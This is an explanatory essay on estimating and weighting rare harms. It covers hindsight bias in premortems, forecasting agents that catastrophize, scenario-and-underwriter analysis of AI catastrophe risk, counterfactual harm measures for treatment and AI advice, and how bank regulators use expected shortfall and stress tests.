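Experts are prone to a similar effect. The political scientists Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked specialists about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which ended peacefully. Some considered all the more violent endings together, while others considered specific ones, such as a war that stayed local or one that spread. Those who considered specific endings judged a violent ending more likely.

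The change isn't necessarily an error, because dividing up a category can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked. Suppose a doctor gives a discharge a 1% chance of going badly wrong, but then gives five separate paths to that outcome a 0.5% chance each, for a total of 2.5%. Either the 1% was too low because the doctor hadn't thought of some of the paths, or the figures for the paths are too high. The doctor can check this by estimating the chance that the discharge goes well in the same way. If the probabilities of all the outcomes add up to more than 100%, at least some of them are too high.

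Knowing that a disaster really happened has a similar effect. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a classic paper, found that telling people how a historical event turned out made them think that outcome had been more probable beforehand. This happened whether the reported outcome was likely or unlikely, and even when the report was false. Being told the outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant to them.

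Warning people about the bias may not help. *Hindsight bias* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% concluded that a flood was so unlikely that no precautions were necessary. Of those who also knew that a flood had occurred, 57% concluded that it had been likely enough to make the city legally negligent. A third group knew about the flood too but was told to avoid hindsight bias, and 56% of them found the city negligent.

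The effect may be weaker in a premortem, because people know the failure is imaginary, whereas people in the flood experiment learned of a real outcome. But if instructions can't remove the effect, telling a team to "stay objective" after an hour of imagining disasters probably won't either.

### When the imagined failure is too extreme

Imagining disasters can also make an estimate too low. FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* (2026) describes this error in forecasting agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. The agents would imagine the most extreme version of an event, correctly judge it unlikely, and then give that low probability to the whole range of events the question covered.

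For example, the company asked an agent whether the United States would carry out a drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela between October 15 and December 31, 2025. The agent gave a probability of 15% after considering Venezuela's air defenses and noting that there were too few American troops for an invasion. On December 24, the CIA hit an empty dock with a drone, and most of those obstacles didn't apply to that kind of attack.

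In another case, an agent gave a 7% chance to any international inspection of an Iranian nuclear site other than Bushehr. It had focused on the bombed enrichment plants, but the question also covered about thirteen undamaged sites, where inspections had been under way since August. A third agent gave a 3% chance to direct negotiations between Israel and Lebanon because it was considering formal peace talks. The two countries instead held an American-chaired meeting at a UN peacekeeping base.

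In all three cases, the event happened and the agent's forecast was poor, so they can't show how common the error is. FutureSearch acknowledges the risk of hindsight bias, but adds that expert human forecasters had noticed the same tendency and that its researchers also looked for such failures using only information available in advance.

A triage system would be dangerous if it counted only the most vivid form of a harm when estimating risk. Suppose a patient has a 0.2% chance of a sudden, massive heart attack and a 1.8% chance of a less dramatic one that is still serious. If the system considers only the case of someone collapsing in the street, it might put the total at 0.2% and send the patient home, when the correct figure is 2%. To avoid this, it should define the harm broadly before estimating its probability, here as any heart attack that needs treatment.

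A single forecast from an AI agent is also unreliable for more general reasons. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) tested agents built on eight leading models on 287 questions in nine fields, including health, finance and politics. On about a quarter of the questions, the agents did worse on average than a forecaster who always answers 50%. A forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time would also do worse than a constant 50% on a fifth of the questions, so the result doesn't prove poor judgement. But it means planners shouldn't base a decision about a rare harm on one agent's forecast.

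### Scenario writers and underwriters

Assuming a failure helps people find harms they had left out, and it gives them a reason to say what they already know. It also counteracts overconfidence and the tendency to count near misses as successes. It does not make people better at judging how likely the harms are. A vivid, detailed path to failure can seem more probable than it is, and an extreme one can distract from more ordinary versions of the same harm. This is a good reason for some people to write the scenarios and others to estimate their probabilities.

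*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the analysis of catastrophic risks from advanced AI between two teams. One would write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, and the other, made up of insurance underwriters, would independently estimate their probabilities and losses. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would then repeat the process. The proposal responds to the problem that nobody can yet list all the ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, let alone say how likely each one is. A drug regulator, by contrast, knows what liver damage looks like and mainly has to find out how often a new drug causes it.

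The model for this approach is an exercise that American insurers already carry out. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, the US government requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks. The 2024 exercise described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium-137. It specified the wind speed and direction and the districts the contamination would reach. Insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and claims from injured workers.

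That much detail helps an insurer calculate a loss, because the insurer can look up which buildings it covers in the area. But the detail also makes the scenario useless as a guide to probability. The chance of that bomb on that corner at 11 a.m. is practically zero, while the chance of some radioactive attack on some American city is much higher. This isn't a problem for the questions in the Atlanta scenario, which are only about losses. If underwriters also had to estimate a probability, as Carpenter and colleagues propose, they would need to decide which wider group of events the scenario represents.

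To show what the process adds, Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have already occurred, those that someone has imagined but that haven't occurred, and those that nobody has imagined. They start from a standard insurance model, in which the total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of events so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version, the average yearly loss is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss from each. Suppose a company's records show two incidents a year with an average loss of 10, for a total of 20 a year. A scenario team then describes a failure that has never happened, and underwriters give it a yearly probability of 1% and a loss of 5,000. This adds 50 a year, so an estimate based only on the records would have missed most of the expected loss.

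Each round of scenario writing moves some events out of the unimagined group, and under their assumptions the estimate becomes more complete and better calibrated than one based on records alone. They also expect this to limit excessive pessimism, because an underwriter can give a frightening but implausible story a very low probability. The estimate could still be too high if the scenarios overlap. "The laboratory mislabelled the sample" and "the result belonged to another patient" may describe the same failure, in which case an underwriter who prices both will count it twice.

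The case for the process so far rests on a mathematical model and the precedent of terrorism insurance. It isn't clear how well underwriters could estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, since they would have no claims to learn from. In *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, Carpenter (2026) calls on the federal government to run the same kind of exercise for the most severe AI risks. Even if the probability estimates were poor, estimates of the losses would help show which failures would cost more than an insurer or a government could pay.

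Separating the two jobs doesn't remove the bias completely, because underwriters still read the stories. The flood experiment suggests people can be influenced by an outcome someone else described. A hospital could reduce this influence by having its statisticians use past records to estimate the chance of any missed heart attack before they see the doctors' scenarios. They would then revise the estimate only where a scenario pointed to a gap in the records, such as the shortage of data on new mothers. The doctors could write their scenarios without worrying about how likely each one was, and could recommend a cheap safeguard, such as an evening phone call, before anyone had agreed on a probability.

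## Measuring whether a decision made someone worse off

If a patient dies after being sent home from the hospital, the family may ask whether the decision was to blame, because the patient might have lived by staying. Researchers have turned this question into a measure of harm that an AI system could also use when choosing what to do. The measure needs a model of cause and effect, because medical records show what happened to each patient but not what would have happened under a different decision.

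### Causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that determines its value from its direct causes and from unobserved background factors. All the randomness in the model comes from these background factors. Once their values are fixed, the rules determine everything else.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) builds a model of this kind for two imaginary treatments. Half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, who live or die as they would have without it. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

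In the model, each patient may have any of three independent hidden traits. Half of the patients are robust enough to recover on their own, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Untreated patients live if they are robust. Patients on treatment 1 live if they are robust or not resistant, and patients on treatment 2 live if they are not allergic.

To work out what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment, an analyst first uses the actual outcome to narrow down the patient's hidden traits. The analyst then changes the treatment in the model and reapplies the rules to the same traits. A patient who dies after treatment 1 must be resistant and not robust, so they would have died without treatment too. A patient who dies after treatment 2 must be allergic but may or may not be robust, so there is a 50% chance they would have lived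 untreated.

### Harm and benefit

Richens and colleagues define the harm from an action by comparing it with a default action, such as no treatment. Leaving out background information about the patient, the formula is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y\* | a, y) × max(0, U(ā, y\*) − U(a, y))

In this formula, a is the action, y is its outcome, ā is the default action and U is the person's utility. The sum covers each outcome y\* that the default action might have produced for the same person, weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The "max" means that only cases in which the person would have been better off under the default action count as harm. The formula for benefit is the same with the utilities swapped. Averaging over the action's possible outcomes gives the expected harm and benefit before anyone acts.

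If survival has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the expected harm from treatment 2 is the chance that a patient is both allergic and robust, which is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. Treatment 1 has no expected harm, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who survive | 80% | 80% |
| Would have died untreated, but live (benefit) | 30% | 40% |
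| Would have lived untreated, but die (harm) | 0% | 10% |
| Benefit minus harm | 30% | 30% |

The last row matches the rise in survival from 50% to 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that this always happens:

expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default = expected benefit − expected harm

This is because, for any pair of outcomes, one from the action and one from the default, the benefit minus the harm equals the difference between their utilities.

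A system that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in return for the same amount of extra benefit, so it has no preference between the two treatments. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favor treatment 1, because all the deaths under it are caused by the disease, while treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered without it. A defender of expected utility can reply that 20 patients in 100 die either way, so a patient choosing in advance has the same 80% chance of surviving with both.

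### Giving harm extra weight

For people who side with the doctors, Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from utility:

V = U − λh

The number λ (lambda) describes how strongly someone wants to avoid causing harm. When λ is 0, the score is ordinary expected utility. When λ is 1, it takes two units of benefit to justify each unit of harm. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treatment 1 scores higher whenever λ is above 0.

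Setting λ too high can lead to more deaths. Suppose treatment 1 is unavailable. Treatment 2 still scores higher than no treatment, which scores 0.5, as long as λ is below 3. A doctor using a λ of 4 would give treatment 2 a score of 0.4 and leave everyone untreated, so 50 patients in 100 would die instead of 20.

In a second example, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by anything up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return whatever happens, or cancel the investment and give back the $80. The default action is to leave the investment alone.

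An assistant that maximizes the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. A conventional risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a penalty for variance, never chooses the clever trade, whatever the penalty's size. It either multiplies the investment or, if the penalty is high enough, cancels it. The trade doesn't change the variance, and the assistant can't distinguish losses it would cause from losses the market would have caused anyway.

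An assistant that penalizes harm never cancels. Cancelling leaves Alice worse off whenever her investment would have returned more than $80, so its expected harm is about $51. If λ is above about 12, the assistant makes the clever trade, which can't leave her worse off. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20.

### Causing a loss and risking a large one

Counterfactual harm depends on who or what caused a loss. The loss's rarity and severity affect it only through an ordinary average, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of 12,000 has the same expected harm as certainly causing a loss of 12. An aversion to causing harm is therefore different from an aversion to tail risk, and the two can lead to different actions.

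For example, with a λ of 10, which sounds cautious, the assistant multiplies Alice's investment by 20. She would then lose about $2,100 on average in the worst 5% of cases. An assistant that minimized expected shortfall would cancel the investment, because $80 for certain is far better than the worst cases of any other option.

The discharge decision is another example. The original patient has a 2% chance of a heart attack, and we assume for simplicity that the patient bears all the losses. If the default is to send patients home, keeping this patient for observation has an expected benefit of 0.02 × 988 = 19.76 and an expected harm of 0.98 × 12 = 11.76, because most such patients lose a day without benefiting. With a λ of 1, the harm counts double and comes to 23.52, which exceeds the benefit. A harm-averse system would send the patient home, while both expected loss and expected shortfall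 favor observation.

If the default is observation instead, the benefit and harm figures swap. Discharge then has a benefit of 11.76 and a harm of 19.76, so the system keeps the patient for any λ, even though the patient and the probabilities are the same. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that harm-averse systems can still handle risk badly, and they present their measure as a remedy for a different fault.

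### What outcomes alone can't reveal

Richens and colleagues prove that if a system is trained only on outcomes and feedback, no scoring rule works in every situation, including one that gives lower scores to deaths after treatment 2. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. For any objective that depends only on the situation, the action and the outcome, some change in how outcomes arise would make a strictly harmful action score best or tie for best. Retraining the system after the change wouldn't help. An objective that includes the harm penalty never favors a strictly harmful action in this way, provided that the system knows the correct causal model.

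The theorem assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. It also requires a default action and at least two others. Outcomes must matter enough that the best outcome of each action is better than the worst outcome of any other. A patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated would break this condition.

To illustrate the idea behind the proof, suppose a third treatment saves 80% of patients, as treatment 2 does, and has an expected harm of 10%. In one possible world, treatment 2 kills only people who would have died anyway, so its harm is zero. In another, it kills only people who would have recovered, so its harm is 20%. The survival figures are the same in both worlds, so an objective based on outcomes gives treatment 2 the same score in both, even though it is less harmful than the third treatment in the first world and more harmful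 in the second.

The theorem proves that a damaging change exists, not that it is likely, and even a slight excess of harm counts as strictly harmful. The same example also shows a problem with the proposed remedy. A harm-averse system can't learn from outcome data which of the two worlds it is in, so it needs other knowledge, such as the biology of the allergy.

### A smaller dose

Richens and colleagues tried their measure on aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia, using a model that other researchers had fitted to data from randomized trials. The model predicts how much symptoms improve at each daily dose. A patient is harmed if their symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug.

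The dose with the greatest average improvement is 19.3 mg a day. With a λ of 100, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Near 19.3 mg, extra milligrams add little improvement but a lot of harm, so a lower dose can halve the expected harm while reducing the drug's effect by only 0.2%, or cut the harm by 90% while reducing the effect by 2%.

These percentages describe small absolute changes. With the model's published parameters, the best dose improves symptoms by about 10.4 points on average, and its expected harm is about 0.005 points. Cutting that harm by 90% means giving up about 0.2 points of improvement, which makes sense only if harm counts for more than 40 times as much as benefit. Richens and colleagues defend a large λ by arguing that medicine demands a high ratio of benefit to harm. The calculation leaves out side effects, which are a common reason to prefer a lower dose.

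### A rival definition

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a default utility instead of a default action. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse than this default and worse than an outcome another action could have led to. The paper also uses a broader test for causation.

In one example from Beckers and colleagues, a military drone bombs a camp that turns out to hold refugees, whom a rebel group was about to kill anyway. The refugees are no worse off than if the drone hadn't bombed them, yet most people would say that it harmed them. Beckers and colleagues allow an analyst to hold some facts fixed while changing the action. In this case, the rebels never attacked. If the analyst holds that fact fixed, the refugees would have lived without the bombing, so the bombing caused their deaths.

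Richens and colleagues handle such cases by measuring harm along only some causal paths, here leaving out the bombing's effect on the rebels. They also argue that holding facts fixed can assign blame where there should be none. In their example, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier, so the officer could not have saved him. But if an analyst holds fixed the fact that the second sharpshooter never fired, a rescue would have worked, and the officer counts as having harmed the soldier.

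To measure the amount of harm, Beckers and colleagues take the lower of the default utility and the alternative outcome's utility, then subtract the utility of what happened. They use the alternative that gives the largest result and count a negative result as zero. For the two treatments, they set the default to the utility of being cured. Treatment 2 then harms the 20% of patients it kills, including those the disease would have killed. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% of patients die after it and four-fifths of those would have lived with treatment 2.

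Both definitions rank treatment 1 as less harmful, but only one counts anyone as harmed by it. That definition counts those 16% as harmed because it compares each patient's outcome with the outcome under the best treatment for that patient, even though no doctor could have known in advance which treatment that was. Richens and colleagues point out that medicine normally compares a drug with a placebo instead. Their definition is also easier to calculate for something like a drug dose, which can take any value, because the rival definition requires a search through all the possible actions and facts to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect most practical cases to have few enough variables that this won't matter much.

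### Worse off than what?

Both measures need someone to choose a default. Beckers and colleagues object to using "no treatment", because a hospital that turned everyone away would then count as harming nobody. This is a serious fault in a system that only minimizes harm, but less serious in one that also counts benefits, since treatment 2 beats no treatment in the penalized score unless λ is above 3.

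Richens and colleagues treat the default as part of the question, and it depends on who is acting. A passer-by with no duty of care who leaves a sick stranger untreated has failed to help but has not caused harm, because the natural default is no treatment. A doctor who neglects to give the treatment that clinical guidelines require has harmed the patient, because the natural default is to give it.

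The choice of default utility can be just as decisive. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery either cures the patient, for a utility of 1, or causes death with a small probability p. If the default is full health, medication has a harm of 0.5 and surgery has an expected harm of p, so surgery is less harmful. If the patient has grown used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication has no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.5p, so medication is less harmful. Beckers and colleagues see this as a sensible way to avoid gambling when a good enough option is available. But medication remains less harmful even if p is one in a billion, which resembles the extreme caution of maximin.

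People can also choose a default to suit their case. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital whose AI system reads brain scans more accurately overall than human doctors, but misses one patient's operable tumor, and the patient dies. The family compares this outcome with what would have happened if a doctor, who would probably have found the tumor, had read the scan. The hospital argues that using the system was the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with other results that could have occurred under that policy. The formula can't settle this dispute, but each side has to state its default to use it.

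### What a trial can't measure

No patient can both take a treatment and go without it, so a randomized trial can't show exactly how many of the people who died with treatment would have lived without it. It can only set limits on that number. If a trial finds that 50% of people survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment, the share of patients harmed can't be larger than the share who die with treatment (20%) or the share who survive without it (50%), so it is somewhere between 0% and 20%.

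Those limits are the same for treatments 1 and 2 because their survival rates are the same. The difference between 0% and 10% harm in the original example comes entirely from the description of how each treatment works. If nobody knows the causal model, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit in place of the true harm, so that a system never penalizes harm too little. But both treatments would then have a harm of 20%, and the measure could no longer be used to distinguish them.

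In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) note that researchers often narrow the limits by assuming that people who do well with one treatment also tend to do well with another. This assumption is plausible, but no experiment can test it. Information about patients, such as age or medical history, can also narrow the limits when there are only two possible outcomes, but with a continuous outcome the limits often remain too wide to be useful.

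Beckers and colleagues describe a resulting dispute over personalized medicine. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the standard rule of treating whenever the average effect is positive. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl want harm to count for more than benefit. For a single treatment and two outcomes, their approach amounts to treating only if the chance of benefit is more than (1 + λ) times the chance of harm, where λ is the extra weight on harm. Setting λ to zero gives the standard rule, which has a practical advantage because a trial can measure everything required to apply it.

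Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that observers can't infer the harm an AI system attributes to its own actions from its behavior alone, because different internal models can produce the same behavior. To check that a system is avoiding harm, a developer would therefore have to examine its internal model as well as its choices.

### Three treatments in a circle

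With more than two options, some measures of harm can lead doctors to prefer the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Sawant and Stensrud show this with invented figures for patients who have latent tuberculosis, an infection that isn't yet active. Their example has six possible outcomes, numbered from worst to best.

| | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
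|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | – | – |
| 2. Extensively drug-resistant infection | – | 1/2 | – |
| 3. Multidrug-resistant infection | – | – | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent infection | 5/6 | – | – |
| 5. Cured, with side effects | – | 1/2 | – |
| 6. Cured, without side effects | – | – | 1/6 |

Suppose that doctors switch to a new option if it makes more patients better off than worse off. Between half and two-thirds of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and the same range do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But between two-thirds and five-sixths do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. If each patient's results under the three options are independent, the shares are 58%, 58% and 69%. The doctors would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

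The circle arises because this rule counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding some nausea. Giving harm slightly more weight doesn't solve the problem. When results are independent, the circle persists until each harmed patient counts more than 1.4 times as much as each patient who benefits.

The version that Richens and colleagues proposed avoids the circle because it measures the size of each harm. By their identity, benefit minus harm equals the change in expected utility. A doctor who gives harm extra weight therefore switches only if expected utility rises by enough to offset that weight, and it can't rise at every step of a circle back to the first option. If the outcomes have utilities of 1 to 6, as in the table, all three options average 3.5. Any switch would then cause some harm without a net gain, so a harm-averse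 doctor would keep whichever option was already standard, and the choice would still depend on the starting point.

Sawant and Stensrud prefer to define a treatment as harmful if it has a lower expected utility than standard care. This is ordinary expected value, which always produces a consistent ranking and needs only data that trials can provide. However, the ranking depends heavily on the utilities. If the six outcomes are valued at 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst, but values of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10 exactly reverse the ranking. The definition also doesn't separate treatment 1 from treatment 2, and the need to separate them was the original reason for measuring counterfactual harm.

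### Advice that makes an expert wrong

Many AI systems advise people instead of acting alone. For these systems, a natural default is what the person would have decided without the system. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies systems that narrow a long list of possible answers to a short one and require an expert to choose from it. This can raise average accuracy, but if the short list omits the correct answer, an expert who would have found it alone has to choose a wrong one.

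To limit how often this happens, the researchers collect cases that experts have answered on their own and count those in which the expert was right but the short list would have left out the correct answer. They then make the lists longer until the count is low enough. For example, to keep the average harm rate below 5% with 199 test cases, they can allow at most 9 such cases. They can therefore estimate the harm without using the system on real decisions.

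That count equals the true harm only if a shorter list never makes an expert miss an answer that is still on it. No experiment can check this for an individual, because nobody can face the same case for the first time twice. Researchers can test the weaker assumption that shorter lists don't lower the average success rate, but this assumption gives only upper and lower limits on the harm, which are often far apart.

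Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on blurred pictures with 16 possible labels, using data that included 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who had worked with such lists. Every system that shortened the list caused some harm. The most accurate settings exceeded a harm limit of 1%, so staying within it meant accepting more errors overall. The method also treats all mistakes as equally bad. In an emergency department, leaving a torn aorta off the list would count the same as leaving off a pulled muscle, so a low harm rate wouldn't show that the system was safe for rare, severe conditions.

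### Who gets the blame

People often react more strongly to an error that a human would have avoided than to the errors a system prevents. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) gives the example of Cruise's self-driving taxis in San Francisco. In September 2023, a study found that the taxis caused 94% fewer accidents than human drivers providing a similar service. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet while pulling over. California withdrew the company's license, and about a year later General Motors stopped investing in self-driving taxis.

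Lehner and Yeo work out how such reactions could affect a clinic that uses AI to read scans for cancer. In their made-up example, 200 of every 1,000 patients have cancer. Doctors using the AI find 25 cancers they would have missed without it and miss 10 they would have found, so missed cancers fall from 55 to 40. The average value of a reading to the clinic rises from 0.18 to 0.40.

They then add the consequences of blame and credit. A cancer missed because of the AI has an extra loss of 30, for lawsuits and damage to the doctor's reputation, and reviewers have an 80% chance of discovering the cause. A cancer found because of the AI adds 5, but the chance that anyone will notice is only 1%, since few people investigate a correct diagnosis. After smaller adjustments for healthy patients, the average value with AI falls to 0.15, below the 0.18 without it, so the clinic would be better off not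 using the AI even though it finds more cancers.

This result depends on the size of the penalty. If the extra loss were below about 26, using the AI would be worthwhile for the clinic. Hindsight bias could increase the penalty's effect, because doctors reviewing a missed cancer may wrongly believe they would have seen it. Most of the penalty falls on the clinic, while patients have fewer missed cancers either way, so a regulator concerned with patients would have reason to reduce the penalty instead of discouraging the AI.

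How doctors use the system also matters. In simulations, Lehner and Yeo let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and left the rest to doctors. This improved diagnoses most when the AI and the doctors tended to make different mistakes, but the clinic also suffered most from blame under those conditions. The harm from blame almost disappeared when the AI could confirm a cancer but could never clear a patient by itself, and diagnoses still improved more than if the AI had decided every case. Showing doctors the AI's explanations in the remaining cases improved diagnoses further, but some explanations led doctors to the wrong answer, and the clinic suffered from blame again.

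An emergency department could follow the same pattern by letting its triage system flag a patient to stay but never discharge one. If doctors decided on discharges without seeing the system's estimates, the system couldn't cause them to miss a heart attack they would otherwise have caught. Each false alarm would still fill a bed with a patient the doctor would have sent home.

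## How financial regulators prepare for rare losses

When a large bank fails, people who never chose the risk can bear much of the loss. The UK used £137 billion of public money during the 2007–09 financial crisis, according to Dave Ramsden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Regulators therefore require each bank to fund itself partly with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, rather than letting the bank decide how much weight a rare loss deserves. If the bank makes a loss, the shareholders lose first, and depositors are safe until the capital runs out.

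A healthy bank will most likely make a profit next year, so a forecast can't show how much capital it needs. Regulators instead assume that something has gone badly wrong and work out what that would do to the bank.

### Capital for trading losses

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies need capital in case prices move sharply against them, a danger known as market risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators that writes international standards, used to base this capital on 99% VaR, the loss that a bank exceeds only 1% of the time. In 2016 it replaced this with 97.5% expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, mainly because VaR doesn't measure the size of losses beyond the cut-off, as the discharge example showed. During the financial crisis, some banks had trading losses far larger than the capital they held against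 them.

For losses that follow a bell curve, the old and new measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. The change therefore matters most for banks whose worst losses are more extreme than a bell curve implies.

A bank that uses its own model first assumes that selling its positions will take time, from 10 days for the most heavily traded assets to 120 days for the hardest to sell. It then applies the price changes from the worst 12 months for its current positions, using records that go back at least to 2007, and averages the worst 2.5% of the results. It multiplies a recent average of this figure by at least 1.5 to get its main capital requirement. For prices with too few real trades to model, it adds the loss from a stress scenario.

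Regulators also check the model against each day's actual results. They still use VaR for this because it is easier to compare with those results. Losses should exceed a 99% VaR on two or three of the 250 or so trading days in a year. A desk whose losses exceed it more than 12 times in a year has to switch to a standard formula.

The calculation rests on only about six results, the worst 2.5% of a 12-month period, and a future crisis could be worse than any since 2007. The multiplier gives some protection against this, but nobody can work out the right multiplier from those six results.

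The change has also been slow to take effect. At the end of 2026, ten years after the Basel Committee's decision, banks in the UK, EU and US that use their own models still calculate this capital from VaR. The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published its final rules in January 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, or a year later for banks that use their own models. The EU twice postponed the change, to January 2027, partly so that European banks wouldn't face stricter rules than American ones. US regulators proposed it in 2023 and agreed to rework the proposal a year later, after banks objected.

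### A recession that nobody expects

Expected shortfall covers trading losses, but most of a typical bank's losses in a crisis come from loans. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates those losses in a yearly stress test, for which it invents a severe recession and calculates how much capital each large bank would have left. The Federal Reserve's *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Introduction* (2026) compares the latest scenario with the previous one.

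| | 2025 scenario | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Peak unemployment | 10% | 10% |
| Fall in economic output | 7.8% | 4.6% |
| Fall in house prices | 33% | 30% |
| Fall in commercial property prices | 30% | 39% |
| Fall in share prices | 50% | 58% |
| Fall in 10-year government bond yield | 3.3 points | 1.8 points |

The Fed describes its stress test results as hypothetical estimates for an outcome "more adverse than expected". It tends to make the scenario harsher when the economy is doing well, whereas a forecaster would usually become more optimistic. The scenario's details help people calculate a loss but don't show how likely it is, as with the terrorism scenarios that American insurers use.

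The Federal Reserve uses its own models and each bank's data to project the bank's revenue, losses and capital, according to its *2026 June Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Background* (2026). The main result is the ratio of the bank's highest-quality capital to its assets, with riskier assets counting for more, and the minimum ratio is 4.5%.

In the 2026 test scenario, 32 banks would lose a total of $708 billion over nine quarters. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (2026) attributes $625 billion of this to loans, including $203 billion on credit cards. The banks would also earn about $719 billion after expenses, so they would roughly break even over the period. But their combined capital ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2% in the fourth quarter before recovering to 12.7%. Every bank would stay above the minimum, and the lowest, First Citizens, would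 fall to 6.7%.

Normally, the Fed turns each bank's result into a capital requirement called the stress capital buffer:

buffer = the larger of 2.5% and (fall in capital ratio + one year of planned dividends)

The dividends are also a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets. The bank needs this buffer on top of the 4.5% minimum, and the largest banks need a further surcharge. A bank that dips into its buffer can keep operating but faces limits on dividends, share buybacks and bonuses. First Citizens' ratio fell by 4.5 points, from 11.2% to 6.7%, so its buffer under the formula would be at least 4.5% and its total requirement at least 9%. JPMorgan Chase's ratio fell by only 2 points. The ratio fell by less than 2.5 points at 20 of the 32 banks, so many of them would get the 2.5% floor or a buffer close to it.

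The 2026 results didn't change any bank's requirement, however. In February, the Fed voted to keep the existing buffers until 2027 so it could first revise its models in response to public comments.

A small fall in capital doesn't necessarily mean that banks have become safer. The 1.6-point fall was the smallest since 2020, although commercial property and share prices fell further in this scenario than in the previous one. The Asian Banker's *All 32 US banks pass Fed stress test* attributes the small fall to the scenario's design rather than better credit quality. One reason is that interest rates fell less than in the 2025 scenario, which increased banks' income from lending. The models can also distort the results. The Fed said that "unintended volatility" in its models was partly responsible for the 1.8-point fall in the 2025 test, according to the Reg Report's *Fed's 2025 stress test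 shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025).

In September 2026, the Fed voted 6–1 to average stress test results over two years to make them steadier. It will also invite public comment on its scenarios and models every year (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The averaging starts in 2028, and the Fed expects the reforms to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level (鲍, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report). Banks with large trading businesses will face two different market shocks each year, and the Fed will use whichever causes the larger loss.

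Averaging also delays the response to a new danger. If a bank's capital falls by 3 points in one test and 5 in the next, its buffer, before counting dividends, will be 4% instead of 5%. Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the reforms, warned that they would significantly weaken the tests and make banks less resilient. Banking groups replied that public scrutiny makes the tests more accurate and helps banks plan. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official, questioned whether such a test should set capital requirements. He would prefer supervisors to use it more flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

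### Starting from the bank's failure

A bank can pass every stress test its regulator designs and still fail in a way nobody tested. UK rules therefore also require banks to run reverse stress tests, which start from the failure. The bank assumes its business plan has become unworkable, identifies a range of events that could have caused this, and assesses how likely they are. If the risk of failure is higher than the bank is willing to accept, it must take steps to prevent or reduce that risk.

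A bank can fail in this sense long before its capital runs out. Under the UK rules, a plan is unworkable once other firms and investors lose so much confidence that they will no longer deal with the bank or fund it. Suppose a small online bank gets 40% of its deposits through one payments company. If that company moved its customers' money elsewhere, the bank could run out of cash within days, even if every borrower was repaying on time. A recession scenario might never reveal this risk. The bank could limit how much it takes from any one source, or keep enough cash to survive losing the largest.

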